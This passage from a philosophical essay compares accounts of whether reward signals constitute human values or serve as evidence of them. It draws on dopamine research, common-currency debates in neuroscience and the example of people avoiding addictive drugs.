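In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell compare a person's values to a computer-generated object on television, and reward signals to the screen. The object exists only on the screen, yet a viewer can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. On their account, values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes the signals. They acknowledge that people's signals may have no such description, in which case there would be no values to estimate.

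They use the same idea to separate a change in values from a fault in the signal. Having a child can alter someone's rewards for years, so it makes sense to say the person's values have changed. A drug rush is more like half the screen turning blue, which a viewer would blame on the television. But this distinction is hard to draw for long-term addiction, which also alters rewards for years. A chemical cause isn't enough to show that the signal is faulty, since pregnancy also alters rewards partly through chemicals.

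Sripada's talk rejects a related challenge, that a learner with a bad reward function might eventually converge on good aims, just as a Bayesian with poor initial beliefs can converge on the truth. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to a learner's value estimates, which change with experience. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard that makes some beliefs better than others, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

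An evidentialist can accept this and say that the standard is basic value. But evidentialism still depends on an innate observation model in the brain to determine which signals count as evidence of that value. A creature whose model treated other creatures' pain as a sign of value would learn to seek out their pain, and more experience would only confirm what it had learned.

### Dopamine and a common currency

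If a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets cheese, temporal-difference learning raises the value of the sound. Haas writes in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, that researchers in the 1990s found that this algorithm closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things go better or worse than expected.

This is good evidence that brains learn from prediction errors, but it doesn't show what the predictions are about. The two polishing robots made identical updates, although one was predicting its readings and the other was estimating a hidden quantity.

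Behavioural results can be just as ambiguous. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. When no food came, rats that had since eaten their fill pressed as often as hungry ones. The full rats stopped only when pressing brought food and they ate it. An evidentialist can say that eating gave the rats evidence that food was worth less when they were full, while a nativist can say that they learned to expect a weaker signal.

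Researchers also study whether the brain compares unlike things on one scale, a *common currency*. According to Haas, they usually infer from people's choices how much each option is worth to them, then look for brain activity that matches. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, respond to the value of a drink on offer whatever its taste. Sripada defends the idea in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026), and Sripada's talk lists work that extends value-based selection beyond money to moral choices, attention, working memory and mental effort.

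Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reply that activity that rises and falls with value may instead reflect attention or a planned movement. People can also consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale allows. They suggest that brains often learn directly which action to take. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, answer that policy-gradient methods, which do this, are not really free of value. The update in Turner's case, for instance, compares each reward with an average. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people can compare options only by particular standards, which may depend on their current goals.

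A common currency would support evidentialism and nativism equally, because basic value and the expected total of innate signals are both single quantities. Even the goal model combines separate needs into one distance. Sripada's evidence therefore supports the claim that people have some success metric, but it does not favour basic value over the signal. If Hayden and Niv are right, evidentialism and nativism both lose support.

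Better evidence would come from changing what people know about a signal without changing the signal they will get. Suppose volunteers enjoy solving a puzzle, then learn that a pill caused their good mood. If researchers offer the puzzle and the pill together again, a volunteer who maximises the signal should want the combination as much as before. A volunteer who took the mood as evidence that the puzzle was worthwhile should want it less, unless they value the mood itself.

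### Avoiding an addictive drug

Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes describes this as a conflict between the brain's reward function, which would score the drug as good, and its learned value function, which scores the plan of taking it as bad. The value function determines the choice because it evaluates plans before the person acts on them. Some people also, in effect, edit their reward function. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects.

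Byrnes thinks that people's feelings about their innate drives match neither the constitutive nor the evidential reading. The example of a person offered an addictive drug suggests why. The person's value function has learned from other experiences but never from the drug's reward. The person can reject the drug without trying to maximise reward or treating reward as information about anything else. If the person takes the drug, the reward updates the value function, and addiction may follow.

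Nativism easily explains addiction, since the drug produces a strong signal. It can also explain why someone would avoid the drug, if addiction would bring illness and loneliness and so lower the total signal in the long run. But a signal maximiser should accept a drug that was free, harmless and permanently effective. If someone would refuse even that drug, as many would refuse Nozick's experience machine, their refusal needs a different explanation.

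On the goal-based view, people avoid the drug because it would take them further from their setpoints for health and money. Addiction occurs when one goal dominates the rest. Suppose someone is five units short of the drug and two units short of both food and company. With straight-line distance, a unit of the drug brings a reward of 0.85 and a unit of food 0.27. If the distance formula uses tenth powers and a tenth root instead of squares and a square root, the drug's reward rises to about 1 and food's falls below 0.0001. This describes the addict's priorities well, but it doesn't explain how the drug became a goal.

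For an evidentialist, a drug's rush is manufactured evidence, and someone who knows its source can discount it. But a person who could discount it completely could take the drug and ignore the rush, so they would have no reason to fear addiction, apart from the drug's physical harm. The fear makes sense if people expect the signal to change what they want despite what they know. De Font-Reaulx allows for this by calling reward signals *pre-reflective* evidence. They can still influence someone who knows they are misleading, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

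A person who avoids the drug for this reason resembles Everitt and Hutter's chess player, who predicted readings with one model and interpreted them with another, except that the person anticipates the mistake. On this account, addiction occurs when the learning system treats the signal as accurate. But Hibbard's reason for avoiding methamphetamine, that it would damage what he values now, explains the avoidance equally well without requiring a hidden quantity.

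According to a theory that Rigoli describes, people in advanced addiction want the drug intensely but get little pleasure from it. This is a problem for anyone who equates reward with pleasure. Evidentialists and nativists can both avoid the problem by distinguishing reward from pleasure.

A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* doubts that people reject a drug's reward because they have recognised it as bad evidence. Some users say that the drug is awesome and that they value it. The commenter thinks people's reactions depend on how they feel about the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. Those who dislike that idea, perhaps for social reasons, come to see the urge as an intrusion from outside. In the commenter's other example, an allergy pill makes someone so tired that they give up on their work and go to bed. A chemical causes the tiredness, as it does the drug rush, but at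 some point the person stops blaming the pill and just wants to sleep.
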